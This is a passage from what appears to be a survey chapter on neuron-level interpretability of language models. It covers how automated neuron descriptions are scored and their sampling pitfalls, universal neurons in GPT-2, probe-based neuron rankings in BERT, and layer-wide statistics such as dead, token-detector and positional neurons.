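Lee and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors rate descriptions from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them, for neurons whose OpenAI descriptions had scored above 0.35. GPT-4's descriptions received average ratings of 4.3 to 4.4, although its descriptions of neurons chosen in the same way had an average simulation score of only about 0.22. The simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, which probably lowered that score. But the raters judged the descriptions against displays of each neuron's activations,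 and people doing this may accept a description that doesn't help much to predict new activations.

### Top passages and random passages

The score depends heavily on which passages the simulator has to predict. Random passages represent ordinary text, but most neurons are rarely active in them. The neuron in the bank example is strongly active at one token in 10,000. Five random passages contain 320 tokens, so about 97% of samples that size would include no strong activation. A useful score from random text would need thousands of passages per neuron.

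Bills and colleagues therefore reported a second score, based on five top passages and five random ones. The results were more encouraging than on random passages alone, and the threshold of 0.8 applies to this second score. The top passages ensure that there is some activation to predict. The random ones are meant to catch descriptions that are too broad, but five are too few for this.

The bank example shows how much difference this can make. If we treat activations as simply on or off, the correlation for rare events is close to √(precision × recall). Over the whole corpus, "financial institutions" would score √(0.175 × 0.7), or 0.35. In ten passages that happen to include none of the 330 institutions on which the neuron is silent, precision is 100% and the score rises to about √0.7, or 0.84. Five random passages would include one of the 330 only about 10% of the time. The same description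 could therefore score among OpenAI's best or score poorly, depending on the sample. Real top passages about banking would probably mention some other institutions, which would lower the score somewhat.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the description that the feature responds to "stop" would predict activation on every "stop", and could still achieve a high correlation.

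Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two general tests. They took a correct set of labels for a concept and either removed half at random, making the concept too narrow, or added extra labels, making it too broad. The score from a sound measure should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they examined passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number in either set. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random passages, so the fault lies mainly in the sampling rather than the formula. A reliable measure must pass both tests, but passing them does not guarantee that a measure is reliable.

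Pichat and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that descriptions scored lower when the explainer was shown passages with weaker activations. The sampling may also explain this result, because a test built around top passages favours descriptions based on top passages. The lower-scoring descriptions weren't necessarily worse accounts of the neuron.

### Testing the best descriptions directly

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Their first test was observational. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether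 the description covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the descriptions do contain information. But on average, the neuron was inactive on about a third of the examples that fit its description, and the description did not fit half of the text that activated the neuron. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

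The recall figure may be a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the passages with the strongest activations. The precision figure gives each of the 20 examples equal weight, however rare it is in real text, so precision on an ordinary corpus could be higher or lower. Within this group, a higher OpenAI score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). A relationship would be hard to detect because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but the result does mean that the score is not much use for ranking the best descriptions.

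Some descriptions are also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A vague description can look more accurate than it is, because whoever judges it can interpret it broadly enough to match the neuron's activations.

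In their second, interventional test, Huang and colleagues changed activations and observed the output. For example, if a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has when the prompt says 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They built similar tasks about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons at once, and compared groups chosen by their descriptions with groups chosen at random.

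On most tasks the two did about equally well. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons that Huang and colleagues picked for being most active on the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons picked this way accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still well over a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

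A failure with one neuron is weak evidence, since its layer has 6,400 neurons and others may do the same job. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, and it showed that the descriptions barely helped to find the neurons that mattered, though Bills and colleagues had not claimed they would. OpenAI stated that the descriptions cover what activates a neuron and leave out its effects. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the description would not show which.

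### Trained describers

The largest later improvement in scores came from the research lab Transluce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote separate descriptions for the positive and negative activations of each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model with gated feed-forward blocks.

Choi and colleagues' main change was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description was of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documents. Testing so many descriptions with a large model would have been too expensive, so they trained a small model to act as the simulator. They then trained the explainer on the best descriptions, which improved its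 first attempts, and had it write 25 for each neuron. The process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the winning descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer, so they repeated the comparison with an untrained one. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Much of the 0.61 therefore depended on the trained simulator, which may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see.

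This result is not directly comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL because the model, the text and the simulator all differ. Even with OpenAI's original format for the explainer's prompt, descriptions of Llama neurons scored higher than 0.15. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline across layers in GPT-2 XL is not a general rule for language models.

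Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top passages and only five random ones, so their method is no better than OpenAI's at detecting low precision. They found that some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated text, and called for a score based on precision.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each neuron several descriptions. Its method collects 1,000 texts on which the neuron's average activation is high, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly responding to only one thing, the method produced descriptions as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. However, the method always produces five clusters, and a thousand long texts will differ in subject whatever the neuron does, so different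 descriptions may not mean that the neuron responds to several things.

The researchers tested the descriptions by having a language model write texts to fit them. They then measured how often such a text activated the neuron more than an ordinary one did, where 0.5 is chance. When they counted only the best of each neuron's five descriptions, the score was 0.85, but descriptions borrowed from other neurons still scored 0.65. Averaged over all five, the neuron's own descriptions scored 0.65 and the borrowed ones 0.52. The typical description is informative but fairly weak, and choosing the best of five makes even wrong descriptions look useful. This measure is also among those that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

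A description can also be revised using the cases it gets wrong. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 XL, and having GPT-4 revise the description to fit the results. *NeuronScope* (2026) extends this approach with a system of several cooperating models that separates a neuron's activations into components and revises the description of each. On three open models, its descriptions had higher correlation scores than those written in a single pass. Such revision can improve precision because counterexamples may include texts that fit the description but do not activate the neuron, which a list of top tokens omits.

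## Studying neurons one at a time

Researchers can write and score a description for any neuron, but GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, so they have to choose which ones to study closely. Sajjad and colleagues call it concept search when a researcher starts with a neuron and looks for what activates it, and neuron search when the researcher starts with a concept, such as the past tense, and looks for the neurons associated with it. The best-known concept searches in GPT-2 deal with MLP neurons, whereas most neuron searches in BERT rank hidden-state coordinates, so the two sets of results mostly describe different parts of the models.

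### Neurons that recur across training runs

A concept search needs some way to shortlist neurons. Researchers have, for example, picked neurons with unusually high or low variance, or skipped those that never activate. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across models. Training starts from random weights, so the neurons in two models trained on the same data could take on completely different roles. If a neuron has a counterpart in other models that activates on the same tokens, it is probably useful, and Gurnee and colleagues expected such neurons to be more likely to respond to a single thing.

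"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares neurons across five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. The copies of each model differed only in their random starting point. For every neuron in one copy, the paper calculates how strongly its activations correlate with those of every neuron in the other four copies over 100 million tokens, and keeps the highest correlation from each of the four. GPT-2 medium requires about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of copies.

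With so many candidates, the best match may be fairly close even if individual neurons have no special role. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of them. This is roughly a rotation, so it keeps most of the layer's information but breaks up the individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess = average over the other copies of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture)

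A neuron whose best matches average 0.81 and whose best mixtures average 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.56. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the difference. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet only 1.3% of its neurons were universal. It differs from GPT-2 small in its training data and some design details.

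The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar method to GPT-2 small at three points during training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because they used 5 million tokens and judged each pair of models separately. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

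Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, and that the effect was largest in the first layer. This is surprising because the others outnumber the universal neurons by about sixteen to one. The result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

Universal neurons also have distinctive activations. Most have a large negative bias, so they are usually inactive, but they occasionally reach very high values, as we would expect from neurons that detect something specific and rare. For other neurons, the values that go into GELU typically follow a rough bell curve.

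### Sorting neurons into families

After reading many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token in the corpus yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit, is in capitals or is a plural noun. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the label accounts for:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) · σ²(no) + β · σ²(yes)] / σ²(all)

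Here β is the share of tokens labelled yes, and σ² is the variance of the activation over the tokens in brackets. If the label determines the activation exactly, neither group has any variance and the score is 1. If the label is unrelated to the activation, the score is about 0.

For a label with two values, this score is the square of the correlation between label and activation. It is therefore close to precision times recall for a neuron that is either on or off and rarely on. For the invented "bank" neuron, the label "the word 'bank'" would score about 0.68 and "financial institutions" about 0.12. The calculation uses every token, so it accounts for precision, but it can only find patterns for which someone has written a label.

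The table shows the main families that Gurnee and colleagues describe. The layers are those of GPT-2 medium unless stated otherwise.

| Family | What the activation depends on | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | whether the current token is one particular word or word piece | first two layers |
| Alphabet (a type of unigram neuron) | whether the current token is a particular letter or, less strongly, begins with it | as for unigram neurons |
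| Previous-token | the token before the current one | layers 4 to 6, counting from 0 |
| Position | how far into the text the token is | first three layers |
| Syntax | grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | throughout the model |
| Context | the topic, language or type of text | found even in the first layer of GPT-2 small |

Unigram neurons were the most common and are the easiest to read from a token list. Some respond to all four token types for "on", with or without a capital letter or a leading space, while others respond only when the letters stand alone as a word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses these neurons to store information about a token that does not fit in the token's embedding. Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters.

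Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model that activated on the same word, but few of these pairs had nearly identical weights. This may be because both neurons in a pair respond to the same common input but also to different rare ones. If so, two neurons could have the same top tokens and still differ in their weaker activations.

### When the top token is misleading

The tokens that most strongly activate previous-token and context neurons do not show what these neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues noticed previous-token neurons when they found one that was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. Its top tokens would be those that tend to follow a comma, such as " and", " but" and " which", so a reader could easily conclude that the neuron responds to conjunctions.

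They then repeated all their unigram tests with the labels shifted by one position, so that each token carried the label of the token before it, and found many more previous-token neurons. Anyone with a label for a neuron can run the same check. If the shifted label explains more of the variance than the original, the neuron is probably responding to the previous token.

The relevant token can also be the next one, as with the OLMo-7B neuron that is active where "again" is likely to follow. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 medium that lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. The ones that lower the probability of years are active far more often when the next token is a year, so their top tokens are likely to be words that often come before a year. The same problem arises with neurons that raise the probability of a token, such as a well-known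 GPT-2 neuron for " an".

No single token explains the activation of a context neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 medium, for example, is active in medical text, such as abstracts of research papers, and inactive in other text. A list of the tokens that activate it most will include many medical terms because the tokens come from medical text, but the list would look much the same if the neuron responded to the terms themselves. We can tell the difference by holding the token fixed and changing the text around it. If the neuron is active on " the" in a medical abstract but not in a football report, it is responding to the context.

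*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* takes this approach with the weights of GPT-2 small and needs almost no text. The difficulty is that one word's influence on an attention head's output depends on all the other words, because the head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and each weight is a score divided by the total of all the scores. But six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their attention widely, and their scores depend only weakly on which words are present. This keeps the total fairly stable from one text to another, so Gibson measured it on a single ordinary text and treated it as a constant.

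With the total fixed, each token type in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution c to a neuron's input, and the combined effect of the context is roughly a sum:

input from context ≈ Σ pos_i · c(x_i)

Here x_i is the token at position i, and pos_i is the weight that the heads tend to give that position. Gibson set the current token to " the", placed it halfway through the longest text the model can process, and looked for neurons to which some tokens made large contributions. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that seem to respond to recognisable properties of the surrounding text, including some that had not been active on the sample text.

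For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "British", "favour", "colour" and "Labour", while those with the lowest include "favor", "color", "Center" and "Texas". The neuron's input at " the" therefore rises in British or Australian writing and falls in American writing.

The sum is less stable in text such as computer code, which has an unusual share of very common words. It also covers only six heads in one layer, so it estimates how the context raises or lowers the neuron's input. The current token still affects whether the neuron activates.

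### From a concept to neurons

Neuron search needs text with each word already labelled, for example with its part of speech. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ran such text through a model, recorded a vector z for each word, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from z. The probe scored each label as θ · z, with a separate θ for each label, so each coordinate of z had one weight per label. They then ranked the coordinates by the absolute size of these weights.

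They trained the probe to minimise

−Σ log P(label | z) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term rewards correct predictions. The λ₁ penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so only a few coordinates remain. Alone, it might keep just one of several coordinates that carry the same information. The λ₂ penalty counteracts this by spreading the weight across correlated coordinates. This combination is called an elastic net.

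Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to LSTMs, an older type of network, which they had trained for translation and language modelling. A few coordinates were enough for the months of the year, while nouns and verbs involved several dozen. They also used token lists to check the probe's results. For one coordinate in an English-to-French model, the top ten words were nine months and "presidential".

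*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) extended this to BERT-base and three other models. The paper's "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates, and BERT-base has 9,984 of them across its embedding layer and twelve other layers. A probe trained on the 400 highest-ranked coordinates identified parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained on all of them. Dividing sentences into phrases took about 1,000 coordinates, and assigning detailed syntactic categories took about 1,500.

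To check the ranking, Durrani and colleagues trained a probe on all the coordinates, then set 80% of them to zero at test time without retraining. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Coordinates kept | Parts of speech | Syntactic categories |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Top 20% | 90.2 | 75.1 |
| Random 20% | 28.5 | 71.1 |
| Bottom 20% | 16.9 | 59.1 |

The ranking clearly separates the coordinates that the probe uses from those it doesn't for parts of speech. But the top coordinates for syntactic categories are only slightly better than random ones, so it makes little sense to talk about "the syntax neurons".

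Low-ranked coordinates can contain much of the same information as high-ranked ones, even when the ranking is good. Dalvi and colleagues retrained a probe on the bottom 10% of coordinates in a translation model, and it identified English parts of speech with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the top 10%. So even if a study finds that 400 coordinates are sufficient, many other sets could be nearly as good.

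Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a simpler ranking that needs no probe. For two labels, they average each coordinate over all words with each label and take the absolute difference between the two averages. If a coordinate averages 0.6 on past-tense verbs and 0.1 on present-tense verbs, its score is 0.5. With more than two labels, they add up the differences over all pairs. They call this ranking "probeless", and computing it requires only averaging and sorting.

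The probeless score doesn't account for how much a coordinate varies within each group. Suppose one coordinate averages 5 on past-tense verbs and 6 on present-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. It outranks a coordinate that averages 0 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the second separates the tenses almost perfectly and the first barely separates them. Probe weights have the opposite problem, because a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have any influence. Sajjad and colleagues relay a recommendation to rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, which would help with both kinds of ranking.

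### Good probes and bad rankings

Researchers usually judged a ranking by training a probe on its top coordinates and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking. They separated the two effects in multilingual BERT, testing 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

They compared the probeless ranking with two that come from probes. One came from a linear probe like Dalvi and colleagues'. The other came from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each coordinate's values follow a bell curve and builds its ranking by repeatedly adding the coordinate that helps most. They tested both probes on all three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order.

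In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed coordinates than the linear probe did with its own best ones, and sometimes the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way. A researcher who tested each method only with its own probe could easily have preferred the worse ranking.

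Part of the explanation is memorisation. A probe can memorise that "walked" is past tense even if no coordinate represents tense. A standard check is to train the probe on random labels, one for each word type. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, and beyond a certain number of coordinates it was lower for the Gaussian probe. Durrani and colleagues had used the same check on BERT, where selectivity for parts of speech was 14 points with all the coordinates and 32 with the best 400.

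The rankings did capture something real. In layer 7, the probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates, whereas two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection is that a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in their translation models. They ranked coordinates by probe weight and, separately, by how closely each one matched a coordinate in another copy of the model, a method similar to the one Gurnee and colleagues later used for GPT-2. Removing the coordinates that matched best across copies damaged the translations more than removing those ranked highest by probe weight.

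To test whether multilingual BERT uses the top-ranked coordinates, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and observed which words the model then predicted. Zeroing coordinates did not help compare the rankings. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 without affecting the output, and zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

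They had more success by shifting each coordinate towards its average for the other label:

new value = old value + α · (average for the other label − average for the current label)

They set α to 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and reduced it to 0 for the lowest. A successful shift should change only the word's attribute, for instance turning "sleeps" into "slept". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates from the probeless ranking produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, and 49% of all predictions were wrong. Zeroing 50 coordinates from the same ranking produced no such gender changes, and only 1% of predictions were wrong.

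Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probeless ranking is best at finding coordinates that the model uses. It usually achieved more of the intended changes than the other rankings and needed fewer coordinates. But the shift is a multiple of the difference between the two averages, and the probeless ranking picks the coordinates with the largest difference, so it moves the model's state further than the other rankings for the same number of coordinates. A probe has a similar advantage when researchers use it to test its own ranking. A shift of eight times the normal difference may also take the model well outside its usual range.

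The evidence is stronger for the more general point that a method's accuracy with probes is a poor guide to how well it changes the output. The Gaussian method often had the highest accuracy with probes but was usually the weakest at changing the output.

Some later studies start from the model's output and look for the MLP neurons that contributed to it. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) gave Llama-3-8B incomplete sentences and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predicted word. They kept neurons that contributed unusually often to one part of speech, and found them in all 32 layers. Each neuron had to pass a significance test at the 5% level, but about one in twenty unrelated neurons would pass by chance. So they also tested the selected neurons on new sentences, where the pattern of active neurons reliably predicted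 the next word's part of speech.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to trace how neurons work together. They found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. An individual neuron in this group may still have no clear role of its own.

### Six rankings compared

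Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a concept, so a ranking can't be checked directly. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far six methods agree. The methods are the probeless ranking, the Gaussian probe, linear probes with each of the two penalties separately and with both, and a method that measures the overlap between the words with a given label and the words on which a coordinate is highly active. The paper uses each method to rank hidden-state coordinates in BERT-base and two related models, then compares the top 10 to 50 coordinates in each ranking.

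Only a few pairs of the best methods shared over 60% of their top coordinates. In BERT, the elastic net shared up to 66% with the probeless ranking and up to 64% with the probe that used only the λ₁ penalty. The probe with only the λ₂ penalty never shared more than 29% with any other method. The probeless and overlap methods shared at most 30%, although both work directly from activations. Random selections shared less than 3%, so even the weaker agreements are well above chance.

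The last layer was the hardest to interpret. Fan and colleagues combined the methods into a consensus ranking and scored each method's agreement with it from 0 to 1. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the elastic net's score fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while the probeless ranking's score fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. They attribute the drop to strong correlations between coordinates in the last layer. If several coordinates carry the same information, a probe can use almost any of them, and small differences in the method change which ones it uses.

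Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than correctness. Two of the six methods differ only in whether they include the λ₂ penalty, so they tend to raise each other's scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method that found a real but different set of neurons would score badly. They still had good reason to look for an alternative to probe accuracy, because probes trained to recognise one part of speech at a time reached 92% accuracy with 100 random coordinates and 98% with the best-chosen 100.

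### From one neuron to its layer

A well-tested result about one neuron is evidence that a neuron of that kind exists, such as a neuron in GPT-2 medium that is active when the previous token contains a comma. A single example is enough to refute the view that no neuron responds to anything so specific. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how common such neurons are, because researchers rarely pick the neurons they present at random.

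Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. But they chose to study these neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and only 1% to 5% of the neurons in their models are universal, so the finding does not carry over to the rest. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in the last layer of GPT-2 small, where 27 neurons can be read as a mechanism that controls whether the layer intervenes in a prediction. The layer's other neurons, about 3,040, remain opaque.

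Searching for a neuron that matches a concept creates an even stronger selection effect. If a researcher ranks 9,984 coordinates by how well they match the concept and presents only the top one, readers learn nothing about how well a typical coordinate matches.

Testing a random sample of neurons makes it possible to estimate how many neurons in a layer would pass the test. Suppose a researcher draws 50 neurons at random from a layer, applies a test chosen in advance, and 10 pass. The estimate for the layer is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. If none pass, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, which is more than 170 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small. Small random samples also often miss rare neurons. Universal neurons are rare enough in GPT-2 medium that a random sample of 50 would contain none about half the time.

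## Measuring all the neurons of a layer

A layer profile describes the neurons of a layer as a group. To build one, a researcher picks a statistic, computes it for every neuron in the layer or for a random sample, and repeats this for the other layers. The statistic could be the share of a neuron's total activation that falls on one token type, or whether the neuron ever activates. Comparing profiles can show whether neurons that depend on a single word are more common in layer 2 than in layer 10, which hand-picked neurons cannot show.

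A profile should give the distribution of the statistic as well as its average. Suppose the statistic runs from 0 to 1, and every neuron in one layer of GPT-2 small scores 0.10, while in another layer 5% score 1 and the rest score 0.05. Both layers average about 0.10, but the second has about 150 neurons that respond to one token type and nothing else. The median is even more misleading, because it is lower in the second layer. A histogram or the 99th percentile would show the difference.

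Automatically computed statistics can cover every neuron in a layer, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of text. People reading each neuron's examples can cover only a small sample of the neurons.

### Ten neurons from each layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for later work with an experiment in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied a left-to-right model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles, rather than GPT-2 or BERT. They drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total, and split the training text into sentences. For each neuron, they computed the activation at the end of every prefix of every sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. For example, "I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

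Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was, for example, a recurring string of words, and semantic if it was a recurring topic. One neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending with "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television programmes. A neuron in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern that is both shallow and semantic.

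The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more prominent in layers 10 to 16.

Patterns can overlap, as they do for the military neuron, so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean that a typical neuron responds to three or four unrelated things. Some patterns may also be coincidences. Geva and colleagues required three matching prefixes because they thought this unlikely to happen by chance, which is reasonable for a rare word but not for a broad topic. If one Wikipedia sentence in ten were about sport, 25 random prefixes would include at least three about sport 46% of the time. But such coincidences would add semantic patterns in every layer, so they don't explain why the upper layers had more.

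Ten neurons are also too few to characterise a layer of 4,096. If five of the ten respond mainly to topics, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole layer runs from 19% to 81%. Samples this small also make it hard to tell two layers apart. If exactly half of the neurons in each layer responded mainly to topics, the counts in two samples of ten would still differ by four or more about 12% of the time.

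Geva and colleagues counted prefixes, not neurons, which gives 250 per layer. But the prefixes for one neuron tend to resemble each other, so they are not 250 independent observations. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of prefixes, m is the number of prefixes per neuron, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two prefixes from the same neuron. If ρ is 0.5, the 250 prefixes give about as much information as 19 independent ones.

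Combining layers gives 90 neurons for layers 1 to 9 and 70 for layers 10 to 16, enough to estimate a share to within about 10 to 12 percentage points. The broad contrast between lower and upper layers is therefore fairly secure, but the exact layer where semantic patterns become dominant is uncertain.

In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues tested 1,600 neurons, 100 from each layer, without human labels. They took each neuron's top 50 prefixes, removed the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token had a larger effect than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the view that upper-layer neurons depend less on the current token. It does not show that they respond to meaning, because removing the last token would also have little effect on a neuron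 that responds to a token's position in the text.

### Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

Later researchers replaced the human readers with counts that a program can make for every neuron. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of left-to-right models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, which GPT-2's GELU almost never produces. Anyone repeating these counts on GPT-2 has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and the results will depend on that choice.

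Voita and colleagues first looked for dead neurons, meaning neurons that never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Over 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of the largest model, all in its first half. The second half had practically no dead neurons. A neuron that looks dead may still detect something very rare. If activations occur independently, seeing none in 20 million tokens is compatible with a true activation rate of up to about one in 7 million.

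They then looked for token detectors. A neuron qualified if it met two conditions for a set of at most five token types:

- at least 95% of the neuron's activations fell on those tokens
- the neuron activated at least 95% of the time when any of them appeared.

This test is much stricter than reading a list of top tokens, which gives some idea of whether a neuron meets the first condition but not whether it meets the second. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million neurons, or about 0.2%. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

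No layer of that model had detectors for more than about 1,500 token types, but together the layers covered over 10,000. Each layer's detectors mostly responded to tokens that earlier layers had not covered. Two layers can therefore have the same number of token detectors but respond to almost entirely different tokens, which detector counts for each layer would not show.

For positional neurons, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a neuron's state (active or inactive) and the token's position, using texts of 2,048 tokens:

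I = (1/T) · Σ [ f_t · log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) · log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions, f_t is how often the neuron is active at position t, and f is how often it is active overall. If activity doesn't depend on position, f_t equals f at every position and the score is zero. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or 0.69. The researchers counted neurons with scores above 0.05. This threshold misses some clear cases, since a neuron active at only the first ten positions scores about 0.03.

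The second layer of the smallest model had ten positional neurons that together covered the whole text, each active over its own set of position ranges. Positional neurons appeared in two waves, one in roughly the first third of the layers and one in the rest. Larger models relied less on exact position. A positional neuron's top tokens depend only on which words happened to occur at the positions where it is active.

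The OPT model with 350 million parameters did not fit the pattern. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not specific to a few tokens. It applies layer normalisation after each block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. BERT also normalises after each block and GPT-2 before, so the results from the other OPT models may be a better guide to GPT-2 than to BERT. However, this is only one model, and Voita and colleagues did not retrain it with normalisation before each block.

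### Sparse probes by layer

The OPT counts start from a neuron and show which tokens activate it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) starts from a property of the text and tests how many neurons in a layer a probe needs to detect it. It covers seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations.

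Their main tool was the k-sparse probe, which can use at most k neurons. They trained a probe on 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained it on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron remained. F1 is already high at k = 1 if a single neuron signals the property, but becomes high only at a larger k if the information is spread across several neurons.

In early layers, they looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose two words mean something different when apart. Many single neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also activated on a great variety of unrelated phrases, which the probe's test data had not included.

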